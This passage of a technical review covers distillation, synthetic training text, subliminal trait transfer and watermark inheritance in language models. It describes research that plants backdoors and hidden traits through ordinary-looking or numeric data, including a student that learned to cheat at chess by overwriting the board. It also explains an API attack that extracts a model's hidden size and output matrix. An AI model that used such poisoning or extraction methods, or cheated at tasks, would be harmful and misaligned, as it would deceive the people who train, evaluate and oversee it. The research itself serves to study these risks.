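Text is harder to optimize than images because words are discrete, while a pixel's brightness can be adjusted gradually. Sucholutsky and Schonlau avoided this problem by optimizing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Trained on two artificial film reviews, each a table of these numbers, a network achieved 89.9% of the accuracy it reached with the full dataset when its starting weights were known, and 80.0% when they were random. The gap was wider for sorting questions into six types with six artificial sentences, at 97.8% and 69.3%.

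*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) applies gradient matching to pretrained language models. It looks for a small set of texts that minimizes

$$D\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\mathcal{D}_{\text{syn}}, \theta),\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}, \theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ are the pretrained weights and $D$ measures the distance between two gradients. As *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) explains, the method, called GradMM, alternates between adjusting embeddings freely and snapping them back to real vocabulary tokens. A limit on how improbable the text may be keeps it readable. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its pretrained weights, so matching the gradient at that one point can be enough.

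In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimized embeddings for six language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fed them in directly in place of readable text, keeping the original text's next tokens as targets. On six benchmarks, the models did about as well as after training on the original web text, and sometimes better. But the original text was a weak baseline. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smallest model scored 45.79% before fine-tuning, 45.91% after training on 50 passages of real text and 46.46% after training on the unreadable version. The result shows that unreadable inputs can train a model, but it is weak evidence that they can teach it much.

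### Ordinary-looking text with a planted effect

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, optimized text that still reads normally to cause an arbitrary change in the model that trains on it. One language model, the generator, paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second, GPT-2, trains on the paraphrases. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes a large batch of paraphrases.
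2. A fresh copy of GPT-2 trains on them.
3. A score $\Phi$ measures how close the trained copy is to the chosen target.
4. Each paraphrase earns a reward equal to the effect on $\Phi$ of giving that paraphrase slightly more weight in training, and reinforcement learning makes the generator produce more text like the best ones.

With $w_i$ for the weight of paraphrase $i$ and $\mathcal{A}(w)$ for the model that results from training, the reward is

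$$r_i = \frac{\partial\, \Phi(\mathcal{A}(w))}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

One target was a QR code of 21 by 21 squares, matched to a patch of 441 weights in GPT-2's last layer. Each square's color, black or white, set whether its weight should rise or fall. After 200 rounds, training GPT-2 on 98,304 of the paraphrases changed the 441 weights in a pattern that a phone could scan. With about 220 paraphrases per square, each text contributed very little. This result comes from a single run. In a smaller version that used a picture of the number 67, the paraphrases still looked normal.

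A perfect 67 appeared only when the reward accounted for all 96 training steps and used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update by its past gradients. Versions that used plain gradient descent failed. The signal was fitted to a known model and training method, much as Wang and colleagues' noise-like digits were fitted to known weights.

Other targets produced nothing hidden. When the score was based on how well a Llama 3.2 model, used in place of GPT-2, predicted German, Spanish, French or Italian text, the generator started to paraphrase in that language, although its instructions never mentioned translation. Presumably the simplest way to teach a language is to write in it, whereas no ordinary sentence describes a change to 441 weights.

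Pretraining text can also be optimized to teach a model a secret sequence that never appears in the text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes building such text by gradient matching.

Selecting from existing data can also plant a trait in a student model, without any new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method called Logit-Linear Selection on an existing collection of preference data, in which each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. For each item, the method measures how much an instruction to show some trait, such as flattery, raises a teacher model's preference for the better answer. It then keeps the items with the largest increase. Students trained on these items showed more of the trait than students trained on a random selection. The effect also transferred to student models different from the teacher, whereas subliminal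 learning usually does not.

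## Sampled text compared with full probability distributions

Any single sampled text carries very little information about a change in a model's weights. A teacher's full probability distributions carry far more per token, so a student trained on them can learn from much less data, and sometimes learns things that the same amount of text does not teach at all.

### From logits to one token

At each position in a text, a student may receive the teacher's logits for the whole vocabulary, the probabilities the softmax computes from them, only the few largest probabilities, or only the one token the teacher sampled.

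The softmax removes only a constant added to every logit, but it makes many of the remaining differences hard to see. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the logits −1, −4 and 4 produce almost the same probabilities as 1, −9 and 6. Both sets give about 0.007, almost 0 and 0.993, although the second logit is 8 below the third in one set and 15 below it in the other. The exact logarithms of the probabilities would still differ clearly, but the usual distillation loss weights each token by its probability, so this difference has little effect on the loss. In a GPT-2 teacher, only 0.0023% of the token probabilities were above 0.01, or about one token per position. Kim and colleagues got better students by matching the differences between logits directly.

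Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information remains after each cut. They showed models pictures of colored shapes and asked for a one-word answer to questions such as whether the picture contained a blue cylinder. They trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the numbers the models used to produce that answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from Alibaba.

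| What the classifier could use | Accuracy on the object's color | Accuracy on its shape |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal state at the best layer | 85% | 100% |
| Logits of 30 to 40 tokens | 84% | 87% |
| Only the 20 largest logits for each answer | 48% | 64% |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% |

A "yes" or "no" answer carries at most one bit. Many commercial APIs (interfaces through which programs query a hosted model) return the 20 largest logits. These revealed properties of the object even when the question had not mentioned them, though less accurately. This information concerns the picture, not the model's training, but any trace that training leaves in the logits is subject to the same loss when only the 20 largest logits or the answer is available.

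### What exact probabilities reveal about a model

Exact probabilities also reveal facts about the model that produced them. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers, the hidden state $g$, by a matrix $W$ with one row per token:

$$z = W g$$

If the hidden state had only two numbers, every list of 100,000 logits would be a weighted sum of the same two columns of $W$. After two linearly independent outputs, any third would be a weighted sum of the first two. Someone can therefore find $h$, the size of the hidden state, by collecting outputs until new ones stop being independent and counting the independent ones.

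Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to find hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048 for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also recovered the whole matrix $W$ for under $20, apart from an ambiguity that no such attack can remove. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated a hidden size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their raw count was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because faulty outputs inflate the count and hidden sizes are usually powers of two.

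Each model has its own $W$, so its outputs occupy a distinct region of the space of possible outputs. Finlayson and colleagues could tell from one complete output which model had produced it, even among successive versions saved during one training run.

The APIs did not return complete outputs. They gave only the top few log-probabilities, but they also let users add a bias $\beta$ to the logit of any chosen token. A large bias pushes token $i$ into the visible list beside the usual top token $v$. Because the bias multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $e^{\beta}$, the user can undo it:

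$$\log p_i = \log p_v + \log p'_i - \log p'_v - \beta$$

Here $p'$ are the probabilities with the bias and $p$ those without it. With five visible tokens, each query yields four new probabilities, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries. If the API returns only the top token, without probabilities, a user can search for the bias at which each token becomes the top token, but this takes about 800,000 queries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack.

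Exact probabilities can also reveal very small changes in a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected a single step of fine-tuning by averaging the log-probabilities of one output token over repeated requests. Their test cost a thousandth as much as existing methods.

### How little one sampled token reveals

Suppose a trait raises the teacher's probability for one token from 0.10 to 0.11. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher without the trait assigns it 0.10. If the student trains on the teacher's full distribution, the 0.01 gap appears in its gradient immediately and without noise.

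A student that trains on sampled text sees only whether the token occurred. An occurrence is 1.1 times as likely with the trait as without it, and a non-occurrence is 0.989 times as likely. On average, one sampled token provides this much evidence:

$$0.11 \ln\frac{0.11}{0.10} + 0.89 \ln\frac{0.89}{0.90} \approx 0.00054$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two cases, in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Evidence of 100 to 1 requires $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, so the observer needs about 8,500 sampled tokens.

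The same noise affects training. The gradient on the token's logit is −0.90 when the token occurs and 0.10 when it does not. The average is −0.01, the same as the full distribution gives, but single values have a standard deviation of about 0.31. Averaging 8,500 of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.0034, about a third of the size of the average gradient.

The average is right because, as in Menon and colleagues' account of noisy labels, a token $y$ drawn from the teacher's probabilities $p$ gives the same expected loss as $p$ itself:

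$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\log q(y)\big] = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

Given unlimited text, training on samples and training on full probability distributions have the same best solution. The samples can come from different positions, because a trait that shifts many tokens at many positions leaves some evidence at each one, and all of it acts on the same weights. If every position carried as much evidence as in the example, 8,500 tokens, or about 20 pages, would be enough. If only one position in a thousand did, the student would need 8.5 million.

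The identity holds only when the teacher samples tokens from its unaltered probabilities. A teacher that always picks its most probable token would never pick one with a probability of 0.10 or 0.11 if another token were more probable.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) compares the gradients from sampled tokens and from full probabilities. With enough examples, the two average gradients point in nearly the same direction, but further training amplifies the small error left in the sampled one. New text reduces this error, but more passes through the same text cannot, because a fixed dataset remains a single finite sample. Further training on sampled text therefore eventually makes the student's copy of the teacher worse, though more data delays this.

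### Training on the teacher's best answer

Distillation through text does not always aim to recover the whole distribution. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations, not only for each next word, which means lowering

$$-\sum_{t} P(t \mid s) \log Q(t \mid s)$$

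where $s$ is the source sentence, $t$ runs over every possible translation, $P$ is the teacher and $Q$ the student. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they replaced it with a single translation. They found it by beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel and keeps the best ones. The student then trained on that translation with hard labels.

The table gives their results for English-to-German translation. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. The first column of scores comes from choosing the model's most probable word at each step, and the second comes from beam search.

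| Model | Parameters | BLEU, most probable word | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student without a teacher | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, word-level probabilities | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, teacher's best translation | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The student trained on the teacher's translations did better than the one trained on its full probability distributions, though it received less information. The teacher's most probable translation, chosen word by word, held only 1.3% of its total probability on average, so the targets left out nearly all of the distribution. Training on them made the student's own distribution much narrower. Its most probable translation held 16.9% of its probability, compared with 0.9% for the student without a teacher. It also predicted human translations much less well than that student, but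 its own translations were better. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better when it uses its parameters to model the teacher's likely answers instead of all possible ones.

Adding word-level probabilities to this training still helped the smallest students. In a Thai-to-English test, it raised the beam-search score of a student with 8 million parameters from 13.4 to 14.2.

### Keeping only the top few probabilities

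Developers who want the teacher's probabilities often store only the largest ones. Storing all of them for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary, according to Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. They trained 300-million-parameter students on web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, varying how many probabilities they kept at each position. They also tried drawing tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and using each token's frequency in the draw as its target. The table gives the student's loss on text, where lower is better.

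| Tokens kept per position | Most probable tokens | Randomly drawn tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.75 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 2.75 |
| 25 | 2.82 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 2.77 | Not reported |
| 300 | 2.76 | Not reported |

A student trained without a teacher had a loss of 2.81, and one trained on the teacher's full probability distribution had a loss of 2.75. Training on only the teacher's top 25 tokens or fewer was worse than no distillation, and the student needed about the top 300 to come close to the full benefit.

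The reason is a bias in the gradient. If the kept tokens hold a share $M$ of the teacher's probability, the gradient on the logit of a kept token becomes

$$M q_i - p_i$$

This is zero when $q_i = p_i / M$. With $M = 0.8$, a token with probability 0.40 under the teacher ends up at 0.50 under the student, and training pushes every discarded token toward zero. The student becomes overconfident, and more data does not correct it.

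Sampling tokens at random from the teacher's distribution avoids the bias of keeping only the most probable ones, because the samples' average equals the full distribution. The gradient from 12 random tokens differed in direction from the full gradient by 4 degrees, and the gradient from the top 12 by 58 degrees. The top 12 hold more of the teacher's probability at each position, but their errors are all in the same direction, while random errors cancel over billions of positions. Training on an average of only 2.4 different sampled tokens per position still gave a loss of 2.77, better than training without a teacher.

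Truncation seems to do less harm when the student is already a trained model. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) tested a Qwen3 teacher with 4 billion parameters on written-out reasoning. At 93.4% of positions, the teacher put at least 99% of the probability on the top 15 of about 152,000 tokens. They distilled it into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which scored 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, when trained on all the probabilities and 47.7% when trained on only the top 15.

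The scores match, but the students do not. Let $S$ be the set of kept tokens, and let $M$ and $Q$ be the total probability that the teacher and the student give to it. The full divergence splits exactly into

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = M\,\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S) + (1-M)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\bar S} \,\|\, q_{\bar S}) + M \ln\frac{M}{Q} + (1-M)\ln\frac{1-M}{1-Q}$$

where $p_S$ and $q_S$ are the probabilities within the kept set, rescaled to add up to one, and $p_{\bar S}$ and $q_{\bar S}$ are the same for the discarded tokens. Ghita and Desai trained only on the divergence within the kept set. Nothing in this loss teaches the student how the discarded tokens compare with each other, or how much probability they should get in total. At 15 tokens, the student disagreed more with the teacher's full distribution, though its test scores held.

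MMLU-Pro may also be a weak test for this purpose, because all the distilled students, including those trained on full probabilities, scored lower on it than the same model before distillation. Other failures appeared when few tokens were kept. Students often failed to end their reasoning unless the kept set included the tokens that begin and end Qwen's reasoning, so Ghita and Desai had to add them. A second pair of models, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, never ended its reasoning properly with 13 or 26 tokens but worked with 131.

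In some tasks, training on full probabilities gives no measurable gain over training on sampled text. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, gave a model a record of its earlier attempts at a text adventure game, which improved its play, and then trained the same model to play that well without the record. Across six games, students trained on tokens sampled from the teacher, the model with the record, kept 84.2% of the improvement on average. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities kept 82.0%, and each method did better on some games. The teacher's text here already contains the reasoning and commands that the student has to learn, so the probabilities of other tokens add little.

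### A random function learned from unrelated text

Full probability distributions can directly pass on a trait that the sampled text does not display. For example, a teacher that prefers bears may write only numbers while giving "bear" a slightly higher probability at every position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tests this with a small Pythia model that learned a preference for bears by on-policy distillation. The preference transferred at every top-token cutoff shown, most strongly at 5 to 30 tokens, and some cutoffs transferred it more strongly than the whole vocabulary did. At a cutoff of 10 tokens, removing 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but left it above the baseline, so those names account for much of the transfer but not all of it.

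Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, asked whether a student could learn an entirely new skill in this way. They built a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. No text on the internet describes this function. They trained a Qwen3.6 model on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs well, then used that model as the teacher.

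The teacher then continued 250,000 short word lists and answered 10,000 general instructions. Dubiński and colleagues removed every text that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. They trained one student on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, excluding any the filter would have caught, and another on only the sampled tokens. Both students started from the same base model as the teacher.

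They scored the results by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the predictions explain. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the average output scores 0.

| Model | $R^2$ | Answers in the form of four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not reported | 0.1% |
| Student, sampled tokens | 0.00 | 100% |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 | Does not apply |
| Student, top 32 probabilities | 0.38 | 100% |
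| Teacher | 0.92 | Not reported |

The student trained on full probability distributions learned part of a nonlinear function from texts about other things. The student trained on sampled tokens learned nothing about the function, but it did learn to answer with four comma-separated numbers, a format that never appeared in the filtered texts.

The result for the function is less secure than the table suggests because this network was the best of three. For the other two, students given probabilities reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas at 0.27 and 0.26. All three students beat the average, so some transfer occurred each time, but only one clearly did better than a linear formula could.

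Dubiński and colleagues tested whether simpler interventions could produce the same skill. A prompt describing the network's exact structure and one with 128 worked examples both gave larger errors than always answering the average. They then trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal signals at one layer, directly on the task. It matched the student on ordinary inputs, with an $R^2$ of 0.39, but generalized less well. When they added one half to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. When they wrote the inputs as words, the vector scored −0.13 and the student 0.16.

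Sampled tokens transferred a skill that the student already had in a weaker form. The task was to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and the base model was right 27.3% of the time. A student trained on 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, written by a teacher that was good at counting, reached 44.1%. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions reached 26.6%. The students and teachers were trained with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. When Dubiński and colleagues added these matrices only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the student reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. The best prompt reached 29.8% and the best steering vector 48.8%.

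A student built from a different model, Nemotron, did not improve. It scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's text and 9.3% in the control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

Two further experiments transferred behavior through number sequences:

- **A backdoor.** The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on the probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others. The three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. A student trained on sampled tokens needed 4.5 million sequences to reach 8.5%, after a peak of 17.0%. It had a different kind of teacher and different LoRA settings, so the factor of 50 in data is only a rough comparison.
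- **Cheating at chess.** In this test, a model plays a chess engine that it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers steered a teacher until it nearly always tried to cheat. Its students, trained on the probabilities for 100,000 sequences, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for control students.

These effects depended heavily on the settings. With LoRA matrices of the same size on all layers, the backdoor appeared in at most 1.0% of answers. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, and do not estimate how often it happens in practice.

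### Which information survives sampling

How much a sampled token reveals depends on the size of the shift in its probability. For a small shift $\delta$ in a probability $p$, the evidence per token is about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

Doubling the shift from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore cuts the text needed in the first example from 8,500 tokens to about 2,200. Large shifts need very little text. If a teacher has memorized a passage and gives the next word a probability of 0.99, while another model would give it 0.01, a single token carries 4.5 nats, as much as 8,300 tokens in that example. This may be why Borkar and colleagues' student trained on sampled text picked up more memorized passages than their student trained on soft targets. Watermarks rely on many small shifts, but whoever runs the detector knows which tokens to count.

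Sampled text carries almost no information about changes among very improbable tokens. Suppose the probability in Hinton's garbage-truck example rises from one in a billion to three in a billion. The logit rises by 1.1, which is as easy to read as any other change. Getting 100-to-1 evidence of the change from sampled answers would take about 3.6 billion draws. Hinton held that most of an ensemble's knowledge lies in such probabilities, so by his account sampled text would lose most of it.

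A trait can still pass through text because training that changes a model's weights also shifts the probabilities of common tokens, even in unrelated text. The student probably needs more text when the change is more complicated. Answering in a fixed format, or using a skill the model already has, may take only a simple adjustment that many texts together support. The random function has 420 weights of its own, and each text gives only weak, noisy evidence about them. The sampled-token student trained on the same 260,000 texts 20 times, and repeating them could not average out the noise. Its score of 0.00 may therefore reflect too little text, since the backdoor did transfer through sampled tokens once the student had millions of sequences.

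## Watermarks and fingerprints inherited by students

Someone looking for traces of a trait in sampled text usually doesn't know which tokens to watch. The owner of a watermarked model does, because the watermark makes the model favor tokens chosen with a secret key. The owner can then test another model for the same preference. If a student trained on the watermarked text shows it, the student has picked up a pattern that readers of the text couldn't see. Researchers call the detectable trace that marked data leaves in a model "radioactivity", a term first used for images.

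### Marked photographs

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, altered photographs so that classifiers trained on them would carry a mark. A classifier's last layer multiplies an image's features by a list of weights for each class to get that class's logit. For each class, the researchers chose a random direction $u$ and changed the pixels of that class's photographs, too slightly for anyone to see, so that the features moved toward $u$. The labels stayed correct. Training adds multiples of the features to the class's weights, so the weights also shift toward $u$.

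The test measures the cosine similarity between the weights and $u$, which is 1 if they point the same way. The similarity averages 0 for a random direction in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the standard deviation is 0.044, and a similarity of 0.2 would be 4.5 standard deviations above chance. Sablayrolles and colleagues combined the tests for all classes into one p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the network had never trained on marked images. Because a network trained from scratch learns its own features, they first fitted a linear map between its features and those of the marking network, using unmarked photographs.

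With 1% of the ImageNet training photographs marked, a ResNet-18 trained on random crops gave a p-value of about $10^{-4}$. One trained only on central crops gave a p-value of 0.22, which is not statistically significant. Other architectures also picked up marks made with a ResNet-18. With 2% of the photographs marked, the p-value was about $10^{-12}$ for two of them and $10^{-4.5}$ for a third.

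The mark could also be detected after distillation. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained student networks on the full output probabilities of marked ResNet-18s, then tested the students for the mark. The p-value was 0.03 when 1% of the teacher's training photographs had been marked, 0.0009 at 2% and below $10^{-13}$ at 5%.

Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that an ordinary image watermark leaves no usable trace in a classifier because training ignores features that do not help predict the label. Their own mark is correlated with the label, so learning it lowers the loss. In a language model, the next token is the label, so a student lowers its loss by learning any regularity in the choice of tokens.

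### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme that researchers have tested most. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. Combine a secret key with the preceding token, or the preceding few, to seed a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to pick a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, often a quarter, as the "green list" for this position.
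3. Add a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. Apply the softmax and sample as usual.

With $\delta = 2$, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4. If the green tokens at some position had 25% of the probability, they now have 71%. Where only one token makes sense, the watermark changes almost nothing, so the excess of green tokens in real text is smaller. The green list also changes with the context. "Tea" may be green after "of" and not after "hot", so no single word becomes noticeably more common.

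To check a text, the owner needs the key but not the model. The owner recomputes the list at each position and counts the green tokens, $|s|$, among $T$ tokens in all. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the score as

$$z = \frac{|s| - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens has a $z$ of about 4.9, and about one in two million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that with $\delta = 2$ and beam search, the average $z$ passed 5 after 35 tokens.

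### Detecting the mark in a student

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether the owner of a watermarked model could tell that someone else had trained on its text. The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, using a watermark with $\delta = 3$ and green lists that depended on the two preceding tokens. The student was Llama-1-7B, an earlier model that Meta had trained on different data. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it on mixtures of text that were between 0% and 100% watermarked. The watermark made little difference to the students' benchmark scores.

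Counting green tokens in the student's ordinary output is a weak test. The green list after each pair of tokens is unrelated to the others, so the student can have learned the preference only for pairs that occurred in its training text. The researchers therefore tested the student on those pairs. If the owner could run the student directly, the researchers fed it watermarked text and checked whether each predicted token was green. If the owner could see only the student's answers, they prompted it with the teacher's instructions and scored only tokens that followed pairs found in the teacher's text.

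The table gives p-values for four levels of access, with the share of the student's training text that was watermarked.

| Access to the student | Owner kept the text the student trained on | Owner has only other watermarked text |
|---|---|---|
| Can run the model | Below $10^{-30}$ at 1% | Below $10^{-5}$ at 5%, below $10^{-10}$ at 10% |
| Sees only its answers | Below $10^{-10}$ at 1% | Below $10^{-5}$ at 10% |

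The tests scored 225,000 predictions for the first row and 600,000 tokens, or about 10,000 queries, for the second. The owner's stored texts also helped detection when only some of them had gone into the student. With 5% of the training text watermarked and the student open to inspection, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ if one in a thousand of the stored texts had gone into the student, and $10^{-16}$ if one in twenty had.

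Several conditions changed the strength of the trace:

- **The length of the context.** When all the training text was watermarked and the owner saw only the student's text, the p-value was about $10^{-44}$ for lists that depended on one preceding token, $10^{-10}$ for two and 0.04 for four. Longer contexts recur less often, so the student sees each one too rarely to learn its list.
- **How closely the student fits the text.** Multiplying the learning rate by ten lowered the p-value from $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$. Training only small added matrices raised it to $10^{-11}$.
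- **The language of the test.** A student trained on watermarked English gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-2}$ in four other languages.
- **Later training.** For a student with 10% watermarked text, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the evidence from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.

Students can inherit newer watermarks too. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks passed into students trained on a teacher's written reasoning, with p-values far below 0.01. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the watermark depends on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. When a student that lacked these sub-networks was trained on 40,000 watermarked passages, the detector flagged 79.2% of the student's texts with one teacher and 81.1% with another. The rates were 1.4% and 1.3% for students trained on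 unwatermarked text from the same teachers.

### Students of the logits and students of the text

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of distillation. Two students started as copies of the teacher, Llama 2 7B. The first learned to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities on ordinary web pages, and the second trained on text that the watermarked teacher had written. Each trained on about 164 million tokens. A third student, Pythia 1.4B, also trained on the teacher's text, but it differed from the teacher in size, vocabulary and starting weights.

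Gu and colleagues then had each model write 5,000 passages of 200 tokens without watermarking software. The table gives the median p-value of each model's passages, which would be 0.5 for unmarked text.

| Watermark | Teacher with watermark | Student of the logits | Student of the text | Pythia, student of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same green list everywhere, $\delta = 2$ | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ |
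| List set by one token, $\delta = 2$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| List set by one token, $\delta = 1$ | $10^{-5}$ | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| List set by two tokens, $\delta = 2$ | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson's scheme, two tokens | $10^{-75}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Aaronson's scheme, four tokens | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

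Full probabilities gave the student at most a modest advantage in learning the green lists. A bias of 2 on the logits is a large shift, and 164 million sampled tokens are enough to reveal it. More data also helps with watermarks that are harder to learn. Training the student that learned from logits five times as long, on more text, lowered its p-value for lists set by two tokens from 0.1 to 0.012.

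Scott Aaronson's scheme leaves the logits unchanged. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each token $i$ a random score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and always picks the token with the highest $r_i^{1/p_i}$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for it. The watermarked distribution therefore puts all its probability on one token, so the student trained on logits gets no more information than a sampled token provides. The student trained on text learned this watermark better, perhaps because it trained on the repetitive passages that this scheme tends to produce.

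Training on sampled text also worked better than training on logits for a third scheme, in which the favored tokens depend on the position in a long secret sequence. When the teacher could start at any of 256 points in that sequence, the student trained on text reached a p-value of $10^{-4}$, the lowest the test can give, while the student trained on logits reached 0.08. Gu and colleagues suggest that a student can infer the starting point from a whole watermarked passage, but not from the unmarked web pages used in logit training.

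The learned watermark disappeared when Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the students further on ordinary text, whereas Sander and colleagues could still find a trace after a second round of training. Sander and colleagues used a much more sensitive test, which pooled evidence from very many predictions made in contexts suited to revealing the watermark. Gu and colleagues looked for it in single passages of 200 tokens. A watermark can remain in a model even when it is far too weak to detect in a page of text.

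An inherited watermark can also cause text to be attributed to the wrong model. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, with refusals removed. The student answered 71% of a set of harmful questions, none of which the teacher had answered. Its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 under the teacher's key, so the owner's detector would have attributed them to the teacher. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark can show that a language model wrote a text, but not which one.

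### Why the student can start from anywhere

A watermark that favors a list of green tokens, with the list changing in every context, has no meaning for a reader. Filtering the text for suspicious content would remove nothing, because every sentence is ordinary. A student still learns the pattern from sampled tokens alone, so watermarks are early evidence that training on harmless text can pass on something readers would not notice.

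A student learns a watermark more directly than it learns a trait in subliminal learning, because the pattern is in the training tokens themselves. After a given pair of tokens, the teacher's text contains green tokens more often than it would without the watermark, and the student minimizes its loss on that text by giving those tokens the same extra probability. Any model that fits the text well will do this, whatever its initial weights, so Pythia learned the watermark about as well as a copy of the teacher did.

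Subliminal learning requires more than reproducing the statistics of the text. If a teacher prefers owls but writes only numbers, the student acquires that preference only if the updates that improve its number predictions also change what it says about animals. A shared or closely matched initialization matters because it gives the same update similar side effects in both models.

A watermark has hardly any such side effects. What the student learns about one context does not carry over to others, as the weak results in other languages suggest. The fixed green list is a partial exception, because its preference for certain tokens applies in every context.

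### Marks designed for the student

A standard watermark raises all green tokens equally, even ones too improbable for the model ever to write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* instead favors the tokens that will do most to make a student prefer green tokens after training. The student's design is unknown in advance, so the method uses a substitute, the proxy model. If the proxy gives token $t$ a probability $q_t$ and all the green tokens together a probability $L$, the teacher's logit for $t$ changes in proportion to

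$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(g_t - L)$$

where $g_t$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. Suppose $L$ is 0.3. A green token with a probability of 0.2 gets a push of 0.14, and a green token with a probability of 0.0001 gets almost none. A token outside the list with a probability of 0.4 gets −0.12.

To test a suspect model, the owner takes $n$ contexts with different endings and computes the average probability $g_{\text{obs}}$ that the model gives to the green tokens. If the model has never trained on the marked text, this average should be close to $\gamma$, and a cautious p-value is

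$$p = e^{-2n(g_{\text{obs}} - \gamma)^2}$$

With 10,000 contexts and $\gamma = 0.25$, an average of 0.265, which is 1.5 percentage points above $\gamma$, is enough to give a p-value of 0.011. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method gave an average p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list that reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount. The method also worked when the owner did not know the student's architecture.

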